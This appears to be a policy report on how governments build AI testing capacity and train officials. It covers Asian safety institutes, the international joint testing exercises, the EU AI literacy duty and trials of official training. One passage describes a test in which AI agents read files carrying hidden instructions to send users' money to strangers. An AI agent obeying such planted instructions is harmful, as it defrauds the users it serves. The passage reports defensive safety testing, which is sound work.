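Japan's institute belongs to the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body. It published guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming in September 2024, and much of its work with other countries has been making tests usable in Japanese. It sent someone to Singapore's first challenge and was the Japanese partner for the second, so it chose the country's red teamers. It announces the results of international tests in Japanese and English, as in its *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*.

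Teresa Tsukiji of the Japan Deep Learning Association co-wrote the University of Tokyo's event report and is also listed among the contributors to a later test of AI agents by the safety institutes. If a few people in each country go on from a contest to official testing, the contest may be worth running even if the others do nothing further. One case is not enough to establish how often this happens, and she might have joined the later test anyway.

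South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024 and wrote it into law through Article 12 of the AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026. Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, summarises the institute's task as research and analysis of safety risks, and cooperation. Her summary mentions neither education nor public awareness. A separate article covers securing AI professionals, according to the Act's table of contents published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). An amendment that took effect on the same day as the Act added support for education on the use of AI and a legal basis for an "AI institute", which appears to be a different body from the safety institute. South Korea thus divides the work as Canada and Australia do, with the safety institute responsible for testing and other bodies for public education.

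The amendment also makes it more important for officials to know what a good test of an AI product looks like. Digital Today reports that public bodies must give AI products priority consideration when making purchases. Officials who buy or use these products do not have to compensate their institution for losses unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. This may encourage cautious officials to try useful tools, but it also gives them less reason to question suppliers closely. Some of the systems they buy may help decide who receives a public service, a use the law classes as "high-impact", according to CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

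Companies also need help. In a December 2025 survey of 101 South Korean AI start-ups, 98 percent said they were not ready to comply with the Act, according to Lee. The government will not impose fines for at least the first year, so a second survey in early 2027 could show whether guidance has helped by the time fines might start.

The South Korean and Singaporean institutes have practised testing together. They gave AI agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service, and checked whether the agents finished them and whether they leaked data in the process. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Report* (2026), a web page that also covers this work, reports that agents could complete a task correctly and still mishandle data, which a buyer who checks only whether the product does its job would miss.

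### How joint tests pass on skills

The International Network, which connects ten of the national institutes and equivalent bodies, set four priorities when it started in November 2024: research, testing, guidance and inclusion. Inclusion meant sharing information and technical tools with countries "at all levels of development", so that more of them could take part in AI safety work (International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024)). Joint tests let the Network pursue several of these priorities at once, since members would improve their methods and learn from each other.

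After a pilot in November 2024, Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led a second joint testing exercise in February 2025. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the exercise. Members prepared 6,000 translated prompts to test whether models' safeguards hold in ten languages. Singapore ran the tests, an AI model graded the answers, and experts in each language checked the grades. In a separate part on cybersecurity, France supplied its own test, which the United Kingdom ran with its testing software, Inspect.

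The human reviewers found mistakes in the automatic grades, especially in languages for which AI models may have less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. They also found that people could disagree about whether an answer was harmful, even with a detailed guide. Agreeing on the software and prompts in advance saved time compared with the pilot.

The third exercise, on AI agents, was the largest. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the part on cyberattacks. Most of the fraud tasks were direct requests to do something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused. In others the request was harmless, but the agent had to read, for example, a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed these tasks if it did what the user asked and ignored the hidden instruction, and failed if it refused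 to do anything. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, shows how members divided the work.

| Work | Members |
|---|---|
| Ran the main tests on fraud and leaks | Singapore |
| Ran variations of these tests | France, South Korea |
| Contributed new tasks and tools | France, Kenya |
| Translated the tasks and judged the results | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea |
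| Ran the cyber tests | Australia, EU, United Kingdom |
| Analysed records of the cyber tests | Australia, Canada, EU, Kenya, South Korea |

The two agents behaved safely in about 46 and 23 percent of the tasks on fraud and leaks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, warn against reading much into these figures, because there were only 156 tasks per language and each agent attempted them once. The findings about method are more useful. Two AI models used as judges disagreed with human annotators in 23 and 28 percent of cases on average, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A Kenyan agency that used an AI model to grade its Kiswahili chatbot would therefore get less reliable results than it would in many other languages.

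In the cyber tests, the models ran into faults in the test environment in 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but a tester who looked only at the score might have underestimated the models' hacking skills. Experienced testers learn to read the full record of what an agent did before they trust the result. The American institute risks losing this sort of knowledge whenever a specialist leaves, and joint tests spread it across several institutes.

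There is good evidence that members acted on what they learned. After the second exercise, annotators complained that the AI judge's verdicts could influence them, so in the third the organisers kept the verdicts off the main annotation sheet. They also used two AI judges instead of one and asked annotators to record problems such as invented content. It is harder to say whether the new methods found more real dangers, because nobody ran the old and new procedures side by side.

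Members learn different things from the exercises. An institute that translates prompts and labels answers learns how safeguards fail in its language, but not how to set up a test, fix it when it breaks or decide what to measure. Australia and Japan ran some of the language tests themselves in the second exercise, as France and South Korea did in the third. Even well-funded members used outside expertise. Australia, for example, drew on researchers from its national science agency (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025)).

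### Kenya: partner or supplier of labels?

Kenya is the Network's only African member. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said at the launch that the Network would help make the benefits of AI accessible to all nations (Kenya News Agency). InterMEDIA describes him as representing Kenya in places where most African countries are not represented.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), by contrast, classifies Kenya's part in the second exercise as "extractive collaboration". Kenyan experts labelled the Kiswahili answers and wrote the Kiswahili analysis, but Singapore tested the models on its own platform, wrote the annotation guide and led the overall analysis. Kenya did not choose the models or define what to measure. The records do not show that Kenya had direct access to the models or a right to repeat the evaluation.

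The criticism is mostly fair, although the word "extractive" suggests that Kenya gave more than it got. Kenya received an analysis of how well safeguards work in Kiswahili, which a company or a richer government might never have paid for. Several wealthy members also labelled answers from tests that Singapore had run, but countries like Canada and France, unlike Kenya, can test models at home the rest of the year.

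The models in the language tests were also open-weight, meaning their developers had published the files needed to run them. To repeat the test, Kenya needed computers powerful enough to run large models and people with the time to do it, but not private access from a company. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) contains the guidelines for translation, evaluation and annotation, so anyone with those resources could copy much of the method.

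Kenya had a larger role in the third exercise. It wrote ten new tasks on fraud, about 6 percent of the test set, including phishing and impersonation. It also wrote the simulated tools that the agents needed. Writing tasks is closer to designing an evaluation than labelling answers is, because the tester has to decide what a safe response would be. Kenyan staff also helped analyse the cyber tests. But Singapore ran the tests on fraud and leaks, and other members ran the cyber tests.

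Dependence on foreign money is a wider problem. The International Science Council (2026) reports that most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies. An adviser at the British High Commission, quoted by iAfrica, says the British government also finances Kenya's work on a national AI policy and offers expertise. Foreign funding pays for work that might not happen otherwise, but a foreign government can withdraw it when its priorities change.

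### The Network without "safety" or "inclusion"

In December 2025 the Network dropped "safety institutes" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom took over as coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, concentrates on the science of testing and the trust people need before they adopt AI. It does not mention inclusion. Writing about the Network's work a few weeks later, NIST referred to promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence. These aims are very different from helping countries at all levels of development.

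The Network's technical work still reflects some of its original aim. After the meeting at which the Network changed its name, members agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, and that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings (UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). Kenya also remains a member. However, the Network's public description no longer includes the promise to help outsiders take part.

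In July 2026 the Network completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), for independent testers inside and outside its member countries. It explains step by step how to choose an existing test, run it and find mistakes. It advises testers to decide first what the evaluation is for, check whether a model may have seen the questions during training, and compare automatic grades with human judgements on a sample. It also refers readers to Moonshot, Inspect and Singapore's starter kit.

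A new testing team in Ghana, for example, could use this document for free. But it doesn't explain how to build a new test, interpret results or test safeguards, and it covers agents only briefly. The team could learn to run an existing English benchmark properly, but would need other help to write one in Twi or to tell a minister what a score of 60 percent means. The Network plans further guidance, particularly on agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a companion article by the French institute, which recommends that testers with little money first ask which result would change somebody's decision, and start with quick tests before paying for thorough ones.

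### Courses and briefings for other governments

The United Kingdom also helps governments outside the Network. In early 2026, two policy fellows at the London School of Economics worked with the British foreign ministry to teach courses on AI governance in the Philippines and Latin America, according to LSE (2026). They planned the sessions with British officials in each country.

The February course in Manila covered AI bills before the Philippine Congress. In March, Mexican officials and legislators met Colombian experts at the Mexican Senate, and officials from Brazil, Argentina and Chile came to the British embassy in Brasília. The Brasília participants included staff of Brazil's data protection authority, which is expected to become the main AI regulator under a proposed law.

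The timing and choice of participants were good, since people who are writing a bill or preparing to enforce one can use a lesson on regulation. LSE calls the programmes an exchange of knowledge and gives no participant numbers or evaluation. In the Philippines, researchers could evaluate the effect fairly easily by comparing the bills before and after February and asking the drafters where each change came from. Some changes would have happened anyway, but a clause that drafters traced to a particular session would be better evidence of the programme's effect than participants' satisfaction.

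The courses taught officials about law and institutions rather than how to test a model. This suits legislators, but regulators will eventually have to judge technical evidence, and a few days of workshops cannot replace staff who do so regularly. Training local trainers is a longer-lasting approach. In July 2026 a centre at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology became a founding member of a UN-supported network for AI capacity building (JKUAT (2026)). If it is funded, a Kenyan centre can teach new officials every year without bringing in trainers from London.

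Many governments also share a briefing, the International AI Safety Report, which assesses the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The British institute helped organise the work on it from the start. Few governments could produce such an assessment themselves, and a shared text makes it harder for a company to give each of them a different account of the evidence. In September 2026, policymakers and academics discussed the main findings of that year's edition at Daystar University in Kenya, according to *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026).

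Such a meeting is useful because busy officials rarely read a long scientific report, and at a meeting they can ask what it means for their country. But attendance shows only how many people the meeting reached. To measure what participants learned, the organisers could ask them a few questions when they arrive and again a month later. The report also covers general-purpose AI worldwide, so a Kenyan official can learn from it about fraud with cloned voices, but not about how well a particular bank's defences work in Kiswahili.

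How useful training is without access to models and computing power depends on what a government wants to do. To find out before release whether a frontier model could help with a cyberattack, a government needs the developer's cooperation. Training cannot replace that cooperation, which even Britain lost for 17 days. But a government can test for itself whether a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice in Khmer if it has trained people who speak Khmer, a modest budget and a contract that allows testing.

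The Network could do more to provide members with computing power without needing developers' help. Singapore already runs tests for other members on its platform. If Singapore gave Kenya an account and some computing time, Kenyan testers could choose an open-weight model, repeat the Kiswahili tests when a new version appears, and publish the results themselves.

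## The European Union: AI literacy as a legal duty

From February 2025, Article 4 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the knowledge and skill needed to use such systems sensibly. The EU weakened this duty in July 2026, a week before national authorities were due to start enforcing it.

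### A safety institute that is also a regulator

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission. It counts as an AI safety institute because, like the national institutes, it studies the risks of general-purpose models and takes part in the International Network's joint tests. Unlike most of them, it also enforces the law.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the amendment that weakened Article 4, expands this role. The Commission wanted the office to supervise AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large platforms and search engines, according to Niestadt's (2026) briefing for the European Parliament, *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The final deal still concentrates enforcement for certain general-purpose systems in the office, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*.

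None of these powers covers AI literacy. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU rules, are responsible for Article 4. The AI Office can only advise organisations on how to train their staff, much as the British and Australian institutes advise other public bodies.

### What "sufficient" meant

Article 4 applied to "providers", which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and to "deployers", which use them in their work. It covered companies and public bodies of every size, including those outside the EU if people in the EU used their systems or were affected by them. Providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff and others who operated AI systems for them, such as contractors.

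The law did not define "sufficient", but organisations had to consider what their staff already knew, what the AI system was for and whom it affected. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from 2025, turned this into four steps. An organisation should give people a general understanding of AI and of the systems it uses, consider whether it develops AI or only uses it, work out what staff need to know about the risks, and base its training on the answers.

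A company whose employees used ChatGPT only to write advertisements or translate texts still had to warn them that it can generate false information. Just asking staff to read a system's instructions might not be enough, but people with a degree or experience in AI development would normally need no further training.

The Commission did not require a particular course, a certificate or a test of what employees knew. An organisation could keep an internal record of its training and other guidance. This made the duty easy to comply with, but even complete records would not necessarily show whether employees had learned anything.

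The duty applied from 2 February 2025, but authorities were to start enforcing it only in August 2026. Even then, their options were uncertain. Cabral (2025) pointed out that the AI Act sets no fine for breaching Article 4, although authorities have other powers. The Commission expected penalties to come from national laws and thought them more likely if poor training had led to an incident. People who suffered harm could sue under national law, but the AI Act gave them no right to compensation.

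### Webinars and a collection of examples

The AI Office supported the duty mainly with explanations and examples. It held a webinar in February 2025, and the Commission published the questions and answers on 7 May, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. The Commission has also created AI courses for its own staff, with separate packages for general users, managers and developers. Many EU agencies can use its learning platform.

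The office's largest contribution was a public repository of what organisations do to train their staff. The April version of the EU AI Office's *Living Repository of AI Literacy Practices* (2025) described 28 practices, of which 14 were fully in place, 13 partly introduced and one planned. They came from members of the AI Pact, organisations that had made voluntary pledges about AI. Nineteen of the practices came from large organisations, and more than half came from organisations working in technology. To correct this imbalance, the office ran a second survey for small firms and public bodies (European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *New survey to gather practices for the AI literacy living repository* (2025)). The repository has since grown to more than 40 examples, including workshops and peer learning as well as formal courses, according to the European Commission's *Revamped repository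 of AI literacy practices*.

The examples are useful to an employer who does not know where to begin. Booking.com, for instance, had its AI specialists help develop basic training for all employees, starting with a series of videos.

They are much less useful for judging whether training works. The survey asked each organisation what impact its practice had and how it monitored that impact. AI & Partners, a small Dutch firm whose entry also promotes a tool for complying with the AI Act, called its impact "substantial" and listed assessments and user feedback among its methods, but gave no results. The AI Office checks contributions for transparency and reliability before accepting them, but the Commission warns in its *Living repository to foster learning and exchange on AI literacy* (2025) that publication implies neither endorsement nor evaluation. Copying a practice does not guarantee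 compliance with Article 4 either.

The repository also cannot show that the duty caused the training. According to the European Commission's *AI literacy practices*, the insurer Generali's entry belongs to a digital training programme that it launched in 2019, five years before the AI Act became law. Generali may still have added lessons on AI because of Article 4.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

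In November 2025, the Commission proposed to drop the general duty on organisations and have governments promote AI literacy instead. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on a different solution in May 2026. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has been in force since 27 July.

| | Original Article 4 | Commission's proposal | Adopted text |
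|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of organisations | Take measures to ensure AI literacy, to their best extent | No general duty | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
| Level required | "Sufficient" | None | No specific level for any individual |
| Duty of the Commission and member states | None in this article | Promote AI literacy | Support organisations' efforts, especially those of small firms |

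The Commission must now also publish practical examples of how to comply. The European Artificial Intelligence Board, which brings together the member states, must adopt recommendations that include common objectives for promoting AI literacy.

Training therefore remains compulsory. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the new duty as an "obligation of means", which requires effort but no particular result. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the original wording, "to their best extent", already protected an organisation that had tried hard and fallen short. The original did, however, name a goal against which an authority could judge the effort.

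Suppose a recruitment firm uses an AI system to rank job applicants. Under the original wording, an authority could have asked whether the recruiters knew enough to notice that the system kept putting older applicants at the bottom, but now it can ask what the firm did to teach them. The firm must still take into account what its recruiters know, how they use the system and whom it affects, so showing the same 20-minute video to recruiters and receptionists might not be enough.

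The AI Act has a stricter rule for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring and credit scoring. Organisations that use these systems must make sure that the people overseeing them have enough training. The omnibus kept this rule but postponed it, along with the other high-risk rules, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Until then, the weaker Article 4 is the Act's main training duty, even for high-risk systems.

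### Should companies or governments be responsible?

The main argument for relieving companies of the duty was cost. In the omnibus, lawmakers argue that strict obligations do not suit every type of organisation and burden smaller firms in particular. They also argue that AI literacy should be a strategic priority whether or not the law requires it. Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecommunications companies, supported the Commission's proposal.

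The Commission estimated that changing the literacy duty would save businesses €222.75 million a year, more than half of the maximum saving it expected from all its amendments to the AI Act. That is about €1 for each of the EU's roughly 200 million workers, less than the wages for five minutes of training. The estimate covers administrative costs, so it may leave out most of the time employees spend learning. The actual saving will probably be smaller than estimated, because the Commission based its figure on a proposal that removed the duty from companies altogether.

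The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the savings estimates for the wider package as simplistic and one-sided, because other effects could outweigh the savings. In this case, the omitted effect would be the cost of mistakes that better-trained employees would have caught, and nobody knows how large that cost is. According to Niestadt's summary of the consultation on the digital package, smaller firms had mostly asked for tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

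Opponents of the change thought the organisations that build and use AI should remain responsible for AI literacy. The EU's data protection authorities wanted any new duty on governments to complement the duty on organisations, not replace it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The consumer organisation BEUC also objected to the change, and the Standing Committee of European Doctors wanted to keep the requirement of a sufficient level of literacy.

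The opponents have the better argument about who should do the training. A government can teach millions of people that chatbots invent facts, but only a hospital knows which AI system its radiologists use and what kinds of tumour that system tends to miss. The argument about burdens is stronger for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write its advertisements, but even the original duty required little of the bakery, since the owner could explain the main risk to the staff in ten minutes. Clearer guidance might have reassured small firms without changing the law.

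The compromise keeps the duty on organisations, as its defenders wanted, but concedes to the other side that they no longer have to aim for a sufficient level of AI literacy. KI-Campus welcomed the outcome as pragmatic in *EU AI Act* (2026), though it is an AI learning platform and benefits when employers have to train people.

### Learning or attendance records?

No survey appears to have established how many organisations trained their staff because of Article 4. The closest figures come from Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training. Milikic's *AI literacy at work* reports that about one in three European workers used or interacted with AI tools at work, but only about 15 percent of all workers had received any AI-related training. Even if everyone who had been trained was using AI, more than half of the users had no training. Low- and middle-skilled workers, older workers and women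 were less likely to have been trained. Milikic does not date the survey or connect the training to the legal duty, so the figures cannot show whether Article 4 led to more training.

Even if a later survey found more training, it would not show that the legal duty caused the increase either. The share of EU businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 13.5 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2025, according to Eurostat figures cited in the think tank brief *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026). Many of these businesses would have trained people without a legal duty, if only to make good use of the software they had paid for.

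Velasco and colleagues found no published evidence that any AI literacy programme achieves what Article 4 requires. They give three likely reasons. Employers mostly teach people to be productive with AI, whereas the law is about understanding how it fails. Course providers can sell training that looks compliant without testing anyone. And most validated tests of AI literacy are designed for students or the general population rather than for people at work.

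For these reasons, Velasco and colleagues advise against a certificate until there is a reliable way to measure learning. They propose three levels of training, with a baseline for everyone, more for people who have to use AI in their jobs, and the most for those who operate or oversee high-risk systems, where mistakes are most serious. They would require an assessment of competence only at the highest level. At the other two levels, employers would document the training, and at the middle level they would also explain why it suits the role. Most employees could therefore still complete the training without anyone checking what they had learned.

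Some voluntary programmes attract many people, but they have not solved this problem. Finland's free online course *Elements of AI* has more than a million graduates worldwide. Britain wants to train 10 million workers by 2030, and people who complete its free courses earn a government-backed badge. Such courses appeal most to people who are already interested, whereas a legal duty can also reach managers who see no need for training.

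The high completion rate on India's platform for officials suggests that people are more likely to finish courses when they are compulsory, but not that they learn more. No study seems to have compared how much similar employees learn from the same AI course when it is compulsory and when it is voluntary.

On present evidence, Article 4 is more likely to make employers record attendance at training than to help their staff learn. Attendance records are the easiest thing for an employer to show an authority or a court, and employers have no duty to find out what their staff know. The duty may still be useful, since some employers may have used it as a reason to offer good training, and people can learn from a compulsory lesson even if they resent it. But its effect depends on the quality of the training, which the law does little to ensure.

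The Board could improve on this by recommending, for example, that employers test staff before the training and again three months later. Staff would check ten outputs from the AI system they use, three of which contain serious mistakes, and the employer would record how many of the three they find. Employers could not be fined for poor results, but the results would show which courses deserve copying, and the Commission could then add those courses to its repository.

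Testing the duty itself is harder, because it applied throughout the EU from the same day. The effect of enforcement may be easier to test. Niestadt reports delays in designating national authorities, so supervision may start later in some countries than in others. Researchers could give the same test to employees in similar businesses in countries where supervision starts early and countries where it starts late, before and after it starts in the early ones. If scores rose faster in the early countries, enforcement would be a plausible reason, although countries that set up their authorities promptly may also be better at training people.

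## Does training or briefing officials change what they decide?

Officials who sign up for a course usually differ from their colleagues before it begins. When researchers invited Brazilian mayors to a talk on research findings, mayors with a college degree were 15 percentage points more likely to attend than those without one, and younger mayors were 7 points more likely than older ones. If attendees had later governed differently from the mayors who stayed away, age or education might have been the reason. To rule this out, the researchers chose at random whom to invite.

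### A 45-minute talk for mayors

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes the Brazilian trial, which the researchers ran at a convention for newly elected and re-elected mayors in late 2016. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors and invited them by email and text message to an extra session. The other 937 could attend everything else at the convention.

A local instructor gave a half-hour presentation on how researchers measure the effect of a policy. She described studies of one policy, sending taxpayers a letter reminding them to pay. She showed a sample letter and listed the features that had worked elsewhere, such as stating the deadline and mentioning that most people pay on time. The mayors had 15 minutes for questions and took home a short written summary.

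Interviewers phoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors had been invited, and reached at least one official in 81 percent of them. In the comparison group, 32 percent of municipalities used such reminders. Attending the session raised the share using them by about 10 percentage points.

This figure is the effect on mayors who attended, and only 38 percent of those invited did. Hjort and colleagues compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, then attributed the whole difference to those who attended. Inviting 100 mayors therefore led only about four more municipalities to use reminder letters. Unless a government can make people attend, the smaller number is the better estimate of what such a session would achieve.

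The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about 20 points. Still, other evidence suggests that something changed. Tax officials, who had not attended the session, gave answers that implied the same effect as the mayors' answers. They also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work, so the information had apparently spread within the town hall. The interviewers asked about online procurement as a check, and the session had no effect on its use, so the invited municipalities were not simply saying yes to every question.

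It is less clear what persuaded the mayors. Some may have been unaware that reminder letters existed, and a recommendation without any research might have worked just as well. The trial shows that the mayors' behaviour changed, but Hjort and colleagues could not observe whether people paid more tax.

### A statistics course for new officials

The mayors learned about one policy, whereas Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, tested whether officials can learn to judge evidence in general. The roughly 200 participants, whom the paper calls deputy ministers, were almost the entire annual intake of Pakistan's elite civil service, chosen from about 15,000 candidates.

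The officials first chose between an introductory book on cause and effect in statistics and a self-help book. A lottery then decided which one they got, with better odds for the book they had chosen, and the analysis accounted for their choice. Both groups wrote two graded essays of about 1,500 words, one summarising the book and one applying it to their job, and the best essays won vouchers. They later watched a lecture by one of their book's authors and discussed it online. Because the self-help group did the same amount of work, extra attention cannot explain the differences between the groups.

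In the academy's regular exams about six months later, the statistics group scored 0.8 standard deviations higher than the comparison group in research methods and 0.5 higher in public policy. A gain of 0.8 would typically put an average official above nearly 80 percent of the comparison group. The researchers had not asked for these exams, which makes the results good evidence of learning. The officials also rated quantitative evidence as more important, by about one point on a five-point scale before the lecture and 1.5 points after it.

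Trained officials were also willing to pay about four times as much public money as the others for the results of a randomised trial. They offered less than the others for data that showed only a correlation, and about the same for a senior colleague's advice.

In the last test, officials chose between a deworming programme and computer labs for schools in a small town. On average, they expected deworming to raise children's later earnings by about 5 percent. The researchers then told them about a randomised trial that had found a 13 percent increase in hourly earnings. Trained officials revised their estimates upwards, while beliefs in the self-help group hardly changed. The share of trained officials choosing deworming rose from 40 to 80 percent, and only those who had underestimated the effect switched.

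The officials made this choice in an exercise, and it did not affect whether any child received a tablet. The researchers had recommended the computer labs beforehand, so that officials who wanted to please them would choose the labs. But officials who had written graded essays about the value of randomised trials could probably still guess the answer their training favoured.

Real budgets would be a better test. *Training Policymakers in Econometrics* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2022), a later registration, lists the officials' actual requests for money from the finance ministry as an outcome. It also describes a second trial, in which 300 tax officers took either the statistics course or an unrelated one. That trial's outcomes include the number of reminder letters sent and the tax collected, which would extend the evidence from decisions to results. However, the researchers registered these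 plans in December 2022, more than a year after the training had ended, so the registration offers little protection against choosing the most flattering outcomes after seeing the data.

### How officials weigh new findings

A course or briefing can change a decision only if officials let the evidence change their minds. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, to estimate how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own municipality. The officials then saw the result of a real study and could revise their estimates. On average they moved their estimates about a third of the way towards the study's result, but about a quarter did not change theirs.

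The officials gave larger studies more weight, but the difference was probably too small. The Colombian study in the experiment was about 11 times as large as the Jamaican one. If size were all that mattered, a perfectly rational reader would have given it about 11 times as much weight relative to their earlier opinion. The officials gave it 1.8 times as much. They also treated studies from the United States much like those from developing countries, although it is debatable which of these places are more like Brazil.

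Researchers disagree about whether officials respond more strongly to good news about a programme than to bad news. Vivalt and Coville, whose work Hjort and colleagues discuss, found that policymakers do, and that they also pay too little attention to how uncertain a result is. A policymaker who reads one encouraging study and one discouraging study of equal quality would then end up too optimistic. Hjort and colleagues found no such tendency in Brazil, but their estimate for the larger studies was imprecise.

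The Brazilian officials, who had no special training, also moved much more than the untrained officials in Pakistan. One possible reason is that the Brazilians first had to decide how many lottery tickets they would give up to see a study, which may have made them take it more seriously.

Neglecting sample size would be a practical problem for officials buying AI systems. Suppose two suppliers both report 96 percent accuracy, but one tested its system on 50 real case files and the other on 5,000. The first system made two mistakes and could easily have made six on a different set of files. An official who treats the two results as almost equally reliable may buy the worse product because it is slightly cheaper. A short lesson could cover this and would still be correct when new models come out.

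### Trials of AI training

The largest trial of AI training for public officials took place in Pakistan's courts. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judicial academy and 1,559 trial judges, about half of those in the country. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that looks up Pakistani laws and judgments before it answers, and randomly divided the judges into three groups.

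| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT and check its answers |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

The targeted course had six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with assignments in which judges practised research, summarising and drafting. The lecturers repeatedly told them to check citations against the original source.

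The first two groups both had the chatbot, so comparing them isolates the effect of the targeted training. Judges with targeted training logged in about 56 times, compared with about 10 times for those with general training. They also asked it more often to improve or summarise a text and less often to answer open legal questions, where the lecturers had warned that invented answers were most likely. This is good evidence of a change in behaviour because it comes from the chatbot's records. Attitudes would have been a poor substitute, because support for using AI in court also rose among judges who had the chatbot but only general training, and they used it far less.

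The evidence on court output is weaker. Districts where more judges had joined the first round of targeted training resolved more cases in 2024. In a district where a fifth of the judges had been trained, the increase was about 6.3 percent, or 1,848 cases a year, and appeals did not become more common. This comparison covers the tool and the course together, so the course's own contribution cannot be separated out.

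The size of the increase is also surprising. If a fifth of the judges produced all of it, each must have resolved nearly a third more cases. Yet trained judges logged in only about one and a half times a week over the first 40 weeks, while an average judge decides more than 25 cases a week. They may have applied what they learned to many cases, or helped colleagues work faster. Part of the increase may also have had another cause, such as other reforms in the same districts.

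To assess quality as well as speed, Mehmood and colleagues used an AI model to compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the training. The results suggest that quality, if anything, improved. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's verdicts about 71 percent of the time. However, in around a fifth of all requests to JudgeGPT, judges asked it to do something close to their own job, such as assessing the right decision or supplying the reasoning. The trial did not test whether judges noticed when the chatbot was wrong, so it cannot show whether training reduced over-reliance.

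*AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports an earlier trial, closer to policy, that randomly assigned senior Pakistani officials to AI workshops. The workshops made officials more willing to adopt AI and changed how much funding they allocated to digitisation. Some officials were also randomly exposed to activism about AI fairness, which reduced both their willingness and the funding. Citizens' ratings of the officials' efforts also rose with the workshops and fell with the activism.

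*Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021), which appears to be the plan for this project, proposed teaching one group of officials about the benefits of AI, a second about its harms and a third nothing.

These results show that the content of a course can push officials towards AI or away from it, but not that either group made better decisions. Officials who have heard only about the benefits may fund a system that does not work, and those who have heard only about the harms may reject one that would have helped people. A safety institute should want participants to buy good systems and refuse bad ones, and total spending does not measure whether they do.

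In a third experiment, described in *How Do Organizations Learn*, Shaukat, Stegmann and Toma shared research on the effects of generative AI with either senior or junior staff at the World Bank. The research spread considerably further when senior staff received it. An institute with time for only a few briefings might therefore start with heads of department, although the experiment measured how information spread and not what anyone decided.

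Most AI training for officials is much harder to judge. The British institute's course and India's iGOT platform have published numbers of participants, as have other Pakistani programmes, but these figures only describe reach. The Express Tribune (2026) reports on an AI module for 108 new officials at the civil service academy, and Digital Pakistan (2026) on a plan to train more than a million civil servants by 2028. De Silva et al. (2026) registered a trial in June, *Evaluating an AI Evidence Intermediary to Improve Research Use*, that will measure how Sri Lankan officials use evidence, but it tests access to an AI tool rather than a course.

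### From reminder letters to frontier models

The Brazilian result is probably close to the best that a short briefing can achieve. Reminder letters are cheap, uncontroversial and easy to copy, and a mayor can simply order them. The evidence for them was still valid two years later. An official briefed on the risks of frontier models is not given a sample letter to copy. The right response depends on the system, the supplier and the people it affects, and the models may have changed by the time the official has to decide. If a talk on such an easy policy leads to four changes per 100 invitations, a talk on AI risk in general will probably lead to fewer.

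Briefings on AI could be made more like the one in Brazil by recommending a single action that an official can take the same week, such as asking for test results in the languages their clients speak before renewing a contract. An institute could present the evidence for this advice in half an hour and check the contracts a year later. This approach would suit many ordinary purchases, but it would not help with risks that nobody has yet turned into a simple instruction.

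The statistics course is a better template for training officials who have to judge new systems, because it taught participants to ask what a claim is based on, and they can ask that about a supplier's sales figures or next year's models. The course also took far more effort than a talk, with a book, two essays and a workshop. The academy could require its new recruits to take part, whereas busy senior officials would be more likely to drop out.

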